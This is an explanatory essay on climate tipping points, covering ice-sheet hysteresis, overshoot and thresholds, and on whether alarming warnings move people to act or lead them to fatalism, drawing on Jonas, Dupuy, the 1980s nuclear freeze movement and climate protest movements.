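# Tipping points and the "too late" response: whether alarm about catastrophe leads people to act or to give up

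## What a tipping point is and what "too late" can mean

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Climate scientists apply the term to ice sheets, coral reefs, forests and ocean currents that may change lastingly once global warming passes a certain level, and call these parts of the Earth system tipping elements. Scientists, campaigners and journalists now regularly warn the public about climate tipping points, but people who study these warnings disagree about their effect. Some expect the prospect of irreversible loss to push people to act while action still helps, and others expect people to decide it is too late and stop trying.

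*Polar 'tipping points' warning as global warming approaches 1.5°C* (Morrison, 2026) describes a report by researchers at the University of Exeter and the British Antarctic Survey, who think that warming may already have crossed the tipping points of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Michael Meredith of the British Antarctic Survey said that for such regions there is "no rewind button", but also that the science "isn't hopeless". Both statements can be true, but explaining how requires some physics and some care about what "too late" means.

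The phrase "tipping point" came from the study of American cities. In the late 1950s the political scientist Morton Grodzins used "tip point" for the share of Black residents at which white households began to leave a neighbourhood in large numbers. The economist Thomas Schelling built mathematical models of the process around 1970, and Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) made the phrase popular. *Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) traces its first climate uses to papers on Arctic ice from 2005 and 2006. In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues introduced climate tipping elements in the paper that established the concept in climate science. They also made a claim about their audience, arguing that smooth projections of change might leave society "lulled into a false sense of security".

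Scientists use the phrase "tipping point" in different ways. Börner and Dijkstra point out in their 2026 preprint, *To tip or not to tip*, that some mean the threshold and others mean the event of tipping, and that a system may cross its threshold and tip much later, or never. Robert Kopp and colleagues have criticised the phrase more broadly.

### Why a system that has tipped does not come back

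In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), Abrams, Pereira and colleagues reviewed how several sciences use the term "tipping point". They reserve it for changes that combine a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence.

A feedback is a loop in which a change either brings about more of itself or works against itself. Amplifying feedbacks are common, and most do not run away. What matters is the loop gain, g, the amount of further change that one unit of change produces after going once round the loop:

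Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

When g is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total settles at 1/(1 − g) times the original push. When g is above 1, each round is larger, and the change continues with no further push, like the squeal of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Arctic sea ice is an example of g below 1. Ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so melting leads to more warming. Abrams and colleagues report that the ice lost to 1 °C of Arctic warming adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C. If every round works like the first, the initial degree becomes roughly 1.4 to 2 degrees in total. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Earth system tipping points*, have high confidence that Arctic summer sea ice has no tipping point, although climate scientists first used the phrase about Arctic ice.

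The Greenland ice sheet gains mass from snow and loses it through melting and through icebergs that break off at the coast. Its interior stands up to about three kilometres above the sea, and air cools by roughly 6 °C for every kilometre of height, so the ice sheet's thickness keeps its surface cold. If the climate warms until melting and icebergs remove more ice than snowfall replaces, the surface sinks into warmer air, melts faster, and sinks further. Below a critical height, this melt-elevation feedback is enough to melt the rest of the ice sheet.

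If the climate cools back to the temperature at which the ice sheet used to be stable, the ice does not regrow, because its surface is now lower, where the air is warmer. If the surface has dropped by a kilometre, for example, the air there is about 6 °C warmer than it was at the old surface under the same global climate, so snow that would once have lasted now melts. For the ice to regrow, the climate has to become cold enough for snow to survive on low ground, which takes far more cooling than undoing the warming that started the loss. The ice sheet therefore has two temperature thresholds, a higher one for collapse and a lower one for regrowth. Between them, either a full ice sheet or bare rock can persist, depending on which was there before. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite a modelling study which found that once southern Greenland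 has lost enough ice to raise the sea by 0.4 metres, full regrowth would need greenhouse gas concentrations below pre-industrial levels and tens of thousands of years.

In this literature, "irreversible" usually means something like that. Abrams and colleagues prefer "persistent", because some tipped systems do recover with enough effort. A lake turned murky by nutrients can clear again if people dredge the sediment or cut the nutrient inflow far below the level that made it murky, but no comparable remedy exists for an ice sheet.

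Coral reefs respond to warming within about ten years, while Greenland's ice sheet would take millennia to disappear. In hot water, corals expel the algae that feed them, which is called bleaching, and they die if the heat lasts or returns too soon. Cooler water alone does not bring the reef back, because young corals need existing reef structure to settle on.

### Why a short overshoot may still avoid tipping

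Once warming passes Greenland's threshold, the ice sheet begins to shrink towards a new state, but it takes centuries to lose enough height for the loss to become self-sustaining. If the temperature falls back in time, the surface is still high and cold enough for the ice sheet to survive. Temporarily going past a temperature limit and then coming back below it is called overshoot. Its danger depends on how far past the limit the temperature goes, how long it stays there, and how quickly the affected system responds.

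Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026), in *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, give a rule of thumb from the mathematics of simple tipping systems. For a given risk, the time that a system can spend beyond its threshold falls with the square of the distance beyond it:

(peak exceedance)² × duration = constant

In their example, an element has a 1% chance of tipping if warming stays above its threshold for 100 years and peaks 0.1 °C above it. If the peak is 0.2 °C instead, the time above the threshold has to fall to 25 years to keep the risk at 1%. At 0.4 °C, by the same rule, it would have to fall to about six years.

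Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *ESD Ideas*, applied this kind of reasoning to a broad set of tipping elements. They estimated that four to seven elements would most likely tip if warming settled permanently at 2 °C. If warming peaked at 2 °C but stayed above 1.5 °C for only 100 years, the most likely number was two to four. On central estimates, an overshoot of under 30 years with a peak below 2.5 °C might avoid any tipping.

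That last result uses thresholds published in 2022, when the central estimate for reefs was 1.5 °C. The estimate has since come down to 1.2 °C, so reefs would still be above their threshold after a return to 1.5 °C, however brief the overshoot. The calculation also ignores interactions between elements and assumes one simple type of threshold. Some systems, possibly including the Atlantic circulation, may tip because warming is too fast, even if it never reaches the level that would tip them under slow warming. An overshoot that goes well above 1.5 °C and ends within 30 years would also require removing carbon dioxide from the air on a scale that is probably not achievable. According to the 2026 review, a return to 1.5 °C by 2100 looks feasible only if warming peaks at about 1.8 °C or lower, while current policies lead towards 2.6 °C.

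So the physics of overshoot does offer a way back for slow elements, and it is narrower than the most hopeful numbers suggest.

### Which elements are at risk, and at what warming

In October 2025 the National Oceanography Centre (2025) put current warming at about 1.4 °C above pre-industrial levels. The estimates below come from the 2026 review by Ritchie and colleagues and cover ten of its twelve elements. The last column shows how long the change would take once under way.

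| Tipping element | Central estimate of threshold (°C) | Range (°C) | Years to tip, with range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 | 1.0–1.5 | 10 |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 | 0.8–3.0 | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 | 1.0–3.0 | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Land permafrost | 1.5 | 1.0–2.3 | 200 (100–300) |
| North Atlantic subpolar gyre | 1.8 | 1.1–3.8 | 10 (5–50) |
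| Mountain glaciers | 2.0 | 1.5–3.0 | 200 (50–1,000) |
| West African monsoon | 2.8 | 2.0–3.5 | 50 (10–500) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 | 2.0–6.0 | 100 (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 | 1.4–8.0 | 50 (15–300) |
| Boreal forest | 4.0 | 1.4–5.0 | 100 (50–100) |

The Atlantic overturning circulation is the system of currents that carries warm surface water north. The subpolar gyre is a rotating current south of Greenland, and its collapse would bring colder, stormier winters to north-west Europe.

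The ranges matter more than the central figures. The range for the overturning circulation runs from today's temperature to one that no current forecast reaches this century, and Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* does not rule out that warming has already passed the threshold. Armstrong McKay and colleagues have widened Greenland's range to 0.8–3.4 °C. They think even the lower end of West Antarctica's range, 1 °C, is too high to be safe, and suggest 0.5 °C as a precautionary limit. They also cite one modelling study that found that West Antarctica's Amundsen Sea sector may have passed its tipping point and another that found it had not. Measurements cannot yet settle such a dispute, because scientists have no empirical method for detecting that a system has crossed its threshold before it visibly changes. When Armstrong McKay and colleagues express "high confidence" about ice sheets,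 they mean that an ice sheet can tip under plausible conditions, not that it will.

A single temperature threshold is also a simplification. The Amazon's threshold depends on warming, but also on rainfall, fire and above all deforestation. If clearing continues, Global Tipping Points projects large-scale degradation at 1.5–2 °C, far below the 3.5 °C in the table. Protecting the forest lets it withstand more warming.

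The 2026 review finds it about as likely as not (a probability of 33 to 66%) that three of the twelve elements will tip if warming settles at 1.5 °C, and that five will tip at 2 °C. At 3 °C, it is likely (a probability above 66%) that eight will tip. In *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks*, a press notice from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), the institute's Nico Wunderling, a lead author of the review, warns that even a small and fairly brief overshoot could trigger up to five. That is the upper end of an uncertain range that includes the possibility that a short overshoot triggers none.

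### Four things that "too late" can mean

People who say it is too late to do anything about climate change may mean that warming has passed one threshold, that the world will miss a target, that all further harm is unavoidable, or that nothing they do matters. In conversation, people easily move from one of these claims to the next, but none of the first three implies the one after it.

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments undertook to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. The central estimate of the tipping threshold for coral reefs is lower than both. Global Tipping Points put the probability that reefs tip at over 99% even if warming settles at 1.5 °C with no overshoot. The world could therefore keep the Paris Agreement and still lose most of its reefs, and passing the reef threshold does not show whether warming will pass 2 °C. Press coverage did not always distinguish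 the reef threshold from the Paris limits. Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth’s first climate tipping point* declared that the planet had "officially passed its first climate tipping point". McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), who wrote the underlying chapter, were more guarded in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*. They agreed that reefs are already reaching a tipping point, but added: "We're not saying everything is now lost." They want more money for reef conservation, because limits on overfishing and polluted run-off raise the odds that some reefs survive until temperatures come down.

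The first claim and the second are physically linked, but only to a limited extent. Some tipping elements release greenhouse gases as they change, and Morrison gives an estimate that emissions from permafrost, wetlands, freshwaters and wildfire could amplify warming by 20 to 30%. That would make every temperature target harder to meet, but human emissions would still cause most of the warming.

The second claim, at least for 1.5 °C, is now close to certain. According to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, every emissions pathway researchers still consider plausible exceeds 1.5 °C at least temporarily. But governments chose the 1.5 °C limit, and the planet as a whole has no known tipping point there. Abrams and colleagues say that gradual global warming should not be called a tipping point. Harm keeps rising with temperature beyond 1.5 °C, as the step from three tipped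 elements to five and then to eight shows. Helen Millman of the University of Exeter therefore argued in Morrison's article that once warming exceeds 1.5 °C, "the next target must be 1.51°C – not 2°C".

Even within a single ice sheet, much of the ice can still be saved after some loss has become unavoidable. By one estimate that Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite, around 30 centimetres of sea-level rise from Greenland may already be unavoidable whatever happens to emissions, but the whole ice sheet holds about seven metres. Antarctica consists of many drainage basins with their own thresholds. A *Nature Climate Change* study that appears in ICCI's *Different Regions of Antarctica Have Distinct Tipping Points for Irreversible Ice Loss* (2026) found that 1–2 °C of warming could trigger the long-term collapse of about 40% of West Antarctica's basins, raising sea levels by roughly two metres.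 Even where ice can no longer be saved, later warming affects how fast it is lost, and therefore whether coastal cities have centuries to prepare or much less time.

The best argument for jumping from one passed threshold to the third claim is that tipping elements could set each other off in a cascade. Most of the interactions between them that scientists have assessed are destabilising, and simple models show that crossing only the lowest threshold could in principle trigger others. Nobody can rule this out, but the size of the risk is unknown, and the strength and sometimes even the direction of the interactions remain uncertain. The warming still to come from past emissions is uncertain too. Some climate models project continued warming after emissions reach net zero, while others project stable or slightly falling temperatures. Climate scientists therefore do not know enough to say that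 everything is settled.

Even if no cut in emissions could change the climate's course from here, people could still prevent much of the suffering. They could build sea walls, plant crops that tolerate heat, and help those whose homes will flood to move early and with some money in hand. The inference is valid only if "all further harm" covers everything that anyone will ever suffer, but then the third claim is far broader than any finding about ice or coral could support.

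Many people reach the fourth claim for a different reason. They may think the world could still avoid most of the damage but believe their own part is too small to matter. Facts about tipping points don't directly address that belief. How much one person's or one country's action can still achieve has to be calculated, and it depends on what others do.

### Fatalism, doomism and efficacy

These beliefs discourage two kinds of action, which researchers call mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation reduces the danger itself, such as replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump to cut a home's emissions. Adaptation reduces the harm from a danger that nobody has prevented, such as fitting shutters before the next heatwave. A person can lose faith in one but not the other. For example, someone who expects the heat to come regardless may still have good reason to buy shutters.

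Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. A driver who doesn't wear a seat belt because "when your time comes, it comes" is a fatalist about road accidents. A fatalist can also be sure that things will turn out well. Doomism is the narrower and more pessimistic belief that it is too late to limit climate change and that collapse is inevitable. A student who stops saving for a pension because she expects society to have collapsed by then is acting on doomism, but she may still wear a seat belt and expect it to work.

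Psychologists distinguish three kinds of efficacy, the belief that action can succeed. Self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to take the recommended action. If a river is rising at the end of a street, a resident has self-efficacy when she believes she can fill and carry sandbags. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would work, in this case that sandbags keep water out. Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can prevent the harm, in this case that enough neighbours will turn up to finish the barrier before the water arrives.

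Any of these can fail while the others hold. Strong people with good sandbags may stay home because they expect no one else to come. A crowd may gather, then leave on hearing that the water will top the wall anyway. Climate change particularly strains collective efficacy, because almost nobody thinks one household can save an ice sheet by installing a heat pump. A tipping-point warning could also weaken response efficacy if listeners take "irreversible" to mean that cutting emissions no longer achieves anything. Nadeau and colleagues name limited reversibility as the feature of tipping points that could make people feel powerless.

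## The case that alarm moves people to act

The scientists who brought tipping points into the climate debate wanted governments to act sooner. When Lenton and colleagues complained about false security, they were criticizing how official science presented the future. In ENN's *Tipping Points In Earth System, Not Always Smooth*, the University of East Anglia, where Lenton then worked, praised the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. But it objected that they tend to portray climate change as a smooth transition.

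If harm grows steadily with warming, waiting can seem acceptable, because ten years of delay add ten years' worth of harm and a society that finds the harm too great can stop there. With a threshold, the last chance to prevent the harm may come before anyone has felt it. Lenton and colleagues supported the idea of a threshold with a workshop of 36 climate scientists and the judgements of 52 experts, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*.

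Early users of the phrase "tipping points" wanted to apply the idea to policy, according to Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), who argue against the phrase in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*. In a 2007 commentary, Lenton and the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber proposed that governments rule out any climate strategy that clearly fails to avert the risk of tipping. They also wanted climate policy to set off a tipping process in the economy towards low-carbon energy.

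James Hansen, then director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, pointed out in *Tipping Point* (2008) that societies had dealt with London's smog and with acid rain only after these "hit us with full force". He thought the same approach would fail for carbon dioxide because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. By his account, only about half of the eventual surface warming appears within two or three decades of a change in greenhouse gases, so people who wait until they feel the damage have already caused a good deal more of it. Hansen gave the world a decade to change its energy system, with steps that included phasing out coal plants that do not capture their carbon dioxide and putting a rising price on carbon.

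Hansen's definitions left room for action even after a threshold had been crossed. He defined the "tipping level" as the amount of greenhouse gas at which large changes follow without any further increase, and the "point of no return" as the later stage at which nobody can stop them. In Grist's *Points of no return ahead*, he said the world had already passed the tipping level, at 300 to 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but had "probably not" reached the point of no return for the ice sheets.

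Deadlines are the weakest part of this kind of warning. In 2006 Hansen gave the world ten years to change the course of global emissions. Five years later, in comments for Carbon Brief's *Hansen*, he called the choice of a decade "prescient", but said calamity would become practically unavoidable if emissions rose for another ten years. He had based the 2006 deadline largely on a tipping point in Arctic sea ice that Armstrong McKay and colleagues now believe does not exist. In *Runaway Climate*, Hansen (2026) still warns about the point of no return. People who remember the first deadline may reasonably wonder how seriously to take later ones.

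### Jonas and the priority of the worse forecast

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, gave alarm a moral foundation in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Modern technology has given people the power to ruin the conditions for human life.
2. Nobody can predict the effects of that power well enough to know in advance which uses of it are safe.
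3. No one may stake the existence or the essence of humanity on the outcome of an action.
4. So when humanity as a whole is at stake, people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss".

This differs from ordinary weighing of risks. Suppose a technology has a 99% chance of making everyone richer and a 1% chance of ending humanity. Someone who weights each outcome by its probability might accept the gamble if the riches were great enough, but Jonas would refuse it however great they were.

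The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Jonas offers as an axiom, without proof. Few people would reject it, but it covers less than it seems to. The rule would apply to a cascade of tipping elements that left a remnant of humanity on what Jonas calls a "ravaged earth", but not to the loss of the coral reefs, which would ruin many livelihoods without putting humanity at stake. The rule also gives little guidance when people predict ruin from both options, as when some fear nuclear reactors and others fear the warming from the coal plants that would run in their place.

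Fear serves two purposes in Jonas's argument. The first, which he called the "heuristics of fear", is to help people find out what they value by noticing what they would dread to lose (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). The second is to motivate people when self-interest does not. People fear a nuclear bomb without being taught to, because it would kill them, but hardly anyone spontaneously fears for strangers who will live in 2150. Jonas therefore thought people had a duty to imagine the calamities of future generations, and a second duty to let the thought move them.

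Hans Jonas's "heuristics of fear" relies on fear that spurs people to act, which he distinguished from fear that stops them from acting. Real audiences may not feel the right kind. 배 (2023), in the Korean article *한스 요나스의 책임 윤리에서 “공포의 발견법”의 실효성 문제와 보완책*, sympathises with Jonas's ethics but doubts that his method works for ecological problems. Campaigners still find it useful, and a September 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, *On the Heuristics of Fear*, applied it to the climate crisis.

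### Dupuy's fated catastrophe

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who builds on Jonas, asks why people who know about a coming catastrophe still do nothing. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he answers that they do not believe what they know, whereas the usual explanation is that they are uncertain. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war with Germany seemed both probable and impossible until it broke out in August 1914. Dupuy blames the ordinary picture of time, in which the future branches into possibilities that are not yet real. A disaster that is only one of these possibilities cannot frighten anyone much. If people prevent it, it never becomes real, and their effort looks wasted.

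Dupuy's remedy, "enlightened doomsaying", is to treat the future as fixed, imagine oneself after the catastrophe, and look back. He illustrates it in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* with the philosopher Günther Anders's version of the story of Noah. Tired of warning people who take no notice, Noah puts on mourning clothes and walks into town. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he says "Tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

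The carpenter has put his finger on the obvious objection. If the ark saves everyone, Noah told his neighbours something untrue.

Most warnings can be correct even if what they warn of is averted, because they are conditional. *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (Dupuy, 2020) gives the example of Bison futé, the French traffic service, which tells drivers how bad the roads would be if nobody changed their plans. If drivers travel at another time and the roads stay clear, the forecast was still correct. Most climate projections are conditional in the same way. Jonas made a related point about alarmists whose disasters never arrive: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

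Dupuy wants more than a conditional warning, because such a warning relies on the branching picture of time that he blames for people's disbelief. He wants an announcement that people take as fact and that still comes true after they react to it. His model is post-war French economic planning. Through consultation, planners arrived at a picture of future growth that was attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on, and their actions then brought it about.

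With a catastrophe, the same method seems to defeat itself. Let p be the announced chance of catastrophe, and R(p) the chance that remains once people have reacted to the announcement. The announcement is accurate only if

p = R(p)

Suppose that announcing any probability p above zero frightens people into removing the danger completely, while announcing p = 0 makes them careless and causes the catastrophe. Then the resulting probability, R(p), is 0 whenever the prophet announces danger and 1 when he announces safety, so no announcement is accurate. Dupuy avoids this by adding the words "barring an accident". If even frightened people leave a small risk, ε, then R(ε) = ε, and a prophet who announces ε is right. The remaining danger keeps people frightened enough to keep it small.

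Dupuy would not accept this translation, because he denies that ε is an ordinary probability. In his view, the one fixed future contains both the catastrophe, as an accident, and its absence, much as a quantum system can be in two states at once. Readers can accept his practical point without the metaphysics. He suggests that repeated near misses during the Cold War may have protected people from complacency. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary for much of the 1960s, thought the world had just been lucky.

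The reply suits nuclear war better than climate change, because a nuclear war either happens or does not, and even a small remaining chance of one is frightening. Climate harm comes in degrees, and some of it has already happened. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, Dupuy (2022) himself suggests that people should perhaps fear one great catastrophe less than a long decline, in which they adjust to worse and worse conditions. Such a decline never quite ends, so it is hard to imagine a time after it.

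Enlightened doomsaying also rules out telling people that it is too late. In his 2020 essay, Dupuy attacks the French "collapsologists", who say industrial civilisation is certain to collapse. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, put the date at around 2030 and wrote that people could now change the course of events only marginally. Dupuy thinks such certainty stops people from acting, just as blind optimism does. He says collapsologists have credited him with the idea that the best way to avoid a catastrophe is to believe it is certain, which he calls absurd. His own distinction between a fated catastrophe and a certain one is so fine that many listeners would miss it.

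### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

Surveys of the public during the nuclear fears of the early 1980s provide some evidence of how many people would behave like the carpenter, which a parable cannot show.

The American freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected nuclear war within a few years. By 1982 as many as eight in ten supported a freeze, and that June hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York. Powell, in a University of Chicago thesis, finds that the expectation of nuclear war also peaked in 1982. Widespread alarm therefore did not prevent mass protest, and probably contributed to it.

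It is hard to say how much fear helped the antinuclear movement. In The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on*, the historian Luc-André Brunet traces the fears of the time to Ronald Reagan's policy of "peace through strength" and the collapse of détente, the earlier easing of tension between the superpowers. Those events gave people reasons to protest as well as to be afraid. The movement also had a simple demand and the support of large churches, and its own campaigning probably spread some of the fear.

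On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States, to about 100 million viewers. Freeze groups had obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, expecting the film to win them support. Overpeck concludes that it had little effect on opinion about a freeze, though it drew many Americans into the debate. Support was already near 80%, so there were few people left to convert. The film also cannot have caused the movement, which had held a mass demonstration in New York seventeen months earlier.

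Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. In the second survey, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less wish to survive one, and felt less able to do anything to prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This result doesn't fit the assumption that people stop trying once they feel less effective.

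The survey is weaker evidence than a controlled trial would be. Many of the changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around it, but other news may have contributed, since Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The survey also recorded people's intentions, which they often don't carry out.

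Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that about 77% of Americans favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but most did nothing about it, not even sign a petition. Fiske saw no evidence that they expected their actions to have consequences. A defender of alarm can answer that most of these people were not alarmed. They expected to die if a nuclear war happened, but they seldom worried about one. In one preliminary survey that Fiske cites, the people who favoured disarmament worried most, while those who thought nuclear war quite possible and impossible to prevent reported little anxiety. This pattern is consistent with alarm leading to action, but it could also arise if people calm themselves by deciding that nothing can be done.

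The boldest claims are about how *The Day After* affected Reagan. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After, rethinking war and nuclear weapons* (2023) features David Craig, whose book credits the film with helping to end the Cold War. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) links the film to a reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. But the same article says he was already a nuclear abolitionist in private, and it lists two other frights from that autumn. In September Soviet computers falsely reported incoming American missiles, and in November Soviet commanders misread Able Archer, a NATO exercise. Reagan's diary, quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, says the film left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to see that nuclear war never came. Freeze campaigners who had watched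 the same film wanted to stop the build-up of the weapons he was relying on.

### Extinction Rebellion and the school strikes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, who was 15, stopped going to school and sat down outside the Swedish parliament. That October the IPCC reported that holding warming to 1.5 °C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, and journalists reported this as a twelve-year deadline. At the end of the month a new British group, Extinction Rebellion, declared itself in rebellion against the government. It recruited people with a talk called "Heading for Extinction and What to Do About It". In January 2019 Thunberg said "I want you to panic" to business leaders at Davos.

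Both movements grew quickly. Organisers counted more than a million school strikers worldwide on 15 March 2019, and several million people joined the strikes that September. In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked roads and a bridge in London for well over a week, and police made more than 1,000 arrests.

These people had heard some of the most frightening claims about the climate, and many of them missed school or risked a criminal record to protest. Alarm evidently does not make everyone give up. But the protests are not evidence of how alarm affected the people who stayed at home, some of whom may have heard the same claims and despaired. Worried people do tend to do more about climate change, but those who join a protest may already have been more willing to act.

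Hansen had been issuing similar warnings for more than a decade before 2018 without bringing millions of people onto the streets. The difference in 2018 was that a teenager showed other teenagers they could strike from school on Fridays, and Extinction Rebellion offered adults a plan for disrupting a capital city. The title of its recruitment talk mentioned both extinction and what to do about it. Alarm may have been necessary for these movements, but nothing in their history suggests it would have been enough.

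Their effect on policy is also uncertain. On 1 May 2019, days after the London blockades, the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, as Extinction Rebellion had demanded. The protests very likely helped, but the declaration was not binding. In June the government set a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050. It had asked its advisers about such a target the previous October, before Extinction Rebellion's first mass protest, and the group had demanded 2025. Campaigners can fairly claim to have made climate change harder for politicians to ignore, but they have less basis for claiming credit for the law.

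### The argument from honesty

Some people would defend frightening warnings even if they moved nobody to act, because they believe the public has a right to the truth. Extinction Rebellion's first demand was that the government tell the truth. Hansen complained in 2008 of a "huge gap" between what scientists understood about warming and what the public and policymakers knew. Dupuy accuses experts of informing governments but keeping quiet in public to avoid being responsible for a panic.

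People deciding whether to buy a house on a low coast, or which party to vote for, need to know what the sea may do. An expert who withholds this for fear that they will despair makes the decision for them, based on a guess about their psychology. They lose time to prepare if the guess is wrong, and they have good reason to distrust the next reassurance if they find out. Americans heard plenty of reassurance about nuclear war in the early 1980s. Overpeck recalls a defence official, Thomas K. Jones, who said that with "enough shovels to go around", people could survive one in ditches covered with doors and dirt.

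This argument also restricts what an alarmist may say, because anyone who defends alarm on the grounds that people deserve the truth has to reject both lies and concealed methods of persuasion. Jonas wondered whether saving the planet might require a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Dinneen reads the remark more charitably, as a warning meant to frighten people into changing while they still have a choice. Dupuy admits that his prophet's method works best on people who do not know that the prophet is using it, but he also describes a more democratic version, in which a group knowingly adopts a picture of the future for itself.

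They also have to keep Jonas's rule for decisions separate from how they report facts. A town may sensibly give the worst forecast extra weight when deciding how high to build a sea wall, but a scientist who passes on only that forecast misleads the town about its risk. By the same standard, an honest warning about Greenland has to mention both the ice that may already be lost and the much larger part that people can still save.

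## The case that alarm teaches people to give up

Most people who object to climate alarm accept that ice sheets and reefs can tip, but they worry about what listeners will conclude. A warning about tipping points makes the danger seem larger, but it can also weaken response efficacy, the belief that acting will work, because a listener may well wonder whether the irreversible change has already begun. If she hears such warnings year after year while emissions stay high, she sees no sign that anyone's efforts make a difference. If she stops trying for that reason, frightening her more would not help.

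### From the *Nature* editorial to "doomism"

In a 2005 lecture, Hansen spoke of climate tipping points "beyond which there is no redemption", and newspapers soon took up the phrase. Russill and Nyssa (2009), in *The tipping point trend in climate change communication*, found 222 articles on climate tipping points in leading British newspapers up to the end of 2007, and 108 in American ones. Journalists rarely defined the term, and they usually speculated about the consequences without saying how likely they were. According to one 2007 article, Earth was heading for "many points of no return", after which "disease, desolation and famine are inevitable".

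The editors of *Nature* had already objected to the phrase "tipping point" in June 2006. According to Kopp and colleagues, they found its scope confusing, thought it put too much weight on deeply uncertain science, and feared it might lead to fatalism. Yet Russill and Nyssa report that the editors recommended the idea for thinking about social change, and quoted Gladwell's claim that a slight push in the right place can tip a world that looks immovable. They evidently thought that thresholds in society might encourage people, while thresholds in the climate might discourage them. This was a guess, since hardly anyone had yet studied how readers react to tipping points.

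The next month Gavin Schmidt, a colleague of Hansen's at NASA, discussed on the blog RealClimate (2006) whether tipping points were the same as "points of no return". He expected a warming planet to pass more and more tipping points, each in a different part of the climate or the living world. On this view, there is no single moment when everything becomes too late, but most newspaper readers got a different picture.

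Mike Hulme, then director of the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, made a related complaint in a BBC essay that November. "The language of catastrophe is not the language of science," he wrote. Scientists can estimate how far the sea will rise, but whether the rise is a catastrophe also depends on what people value and how well they can cope. Hulme thought that campaigners and some scientists were using fear to get the response they wanted, and that they might cause anxiety and fatalism instead. In 2019 he joined Shinichiro Asayama and others in criticising the twelve-year deadline that journalists had taken from the IPCC's report. When such a deadline passes, some people may decide that the scientists raised a false alarm, and others that it is too late.

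*"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, offers some evidence from two British studies. In one, people sorted pictures by how important they made climate change feel and by how much they made the viewer feel able to do something about it. Pictures of disasters tended to make the issue feel important and the viewer feel helpless, while pictures of everyday measures such as saving energy at home did more to make people feel able to act. The other study compared symbols of climate change. Those that experts had chosen, including the West Antarctic ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation, engaged people less than those that members of the public had chosen, such as polar bears and a flooded London.

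O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's title overstates their evidence. They found out how some groups of people in Britain felt about pictures, but did not test whether those who felt helpless did less about climate change than they would have otherwise.

Michael Mann, an American climate scientist, has made the boldest version of the claim. In 2017, after *New York* magazine published a long article on worst-case warming, he and two co-authors argued in the *Washington Post* that doomsday scenarios were as harmful as denial. In *The New Climate War* (2021) he argued that outright denial had become hard to sustain, so opponents of climate policy now relied on other ways of preventing action, including doomism. The comparison with denial makes sense if one writes out what a person expects to gain by acting:

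benefit of action = harm without action − harm with action

Both terms on the right are close to zero for someone who denies climate change, and enormous but equal for a convinced doomist. Either way the benefit is zero, so neither sees a reason to cut emissions.

Mann is therefore right about anyone who fully believes that cutting emissions can no longer reduce the harm. The arithmetic does not show how many people believe this, or whether warnings led them to. Mann also accuses fossil-fuel interests of promoting despair. If they do, they presumably expect it to help them, but they could be wrong about its effect, just as campaigners could be wrong about the effect of fear. Mann does not want scientists to stop warning people. He calls for urgency combined with agency, meaning that people should hear both how serious the problem is and that they can still affect it.

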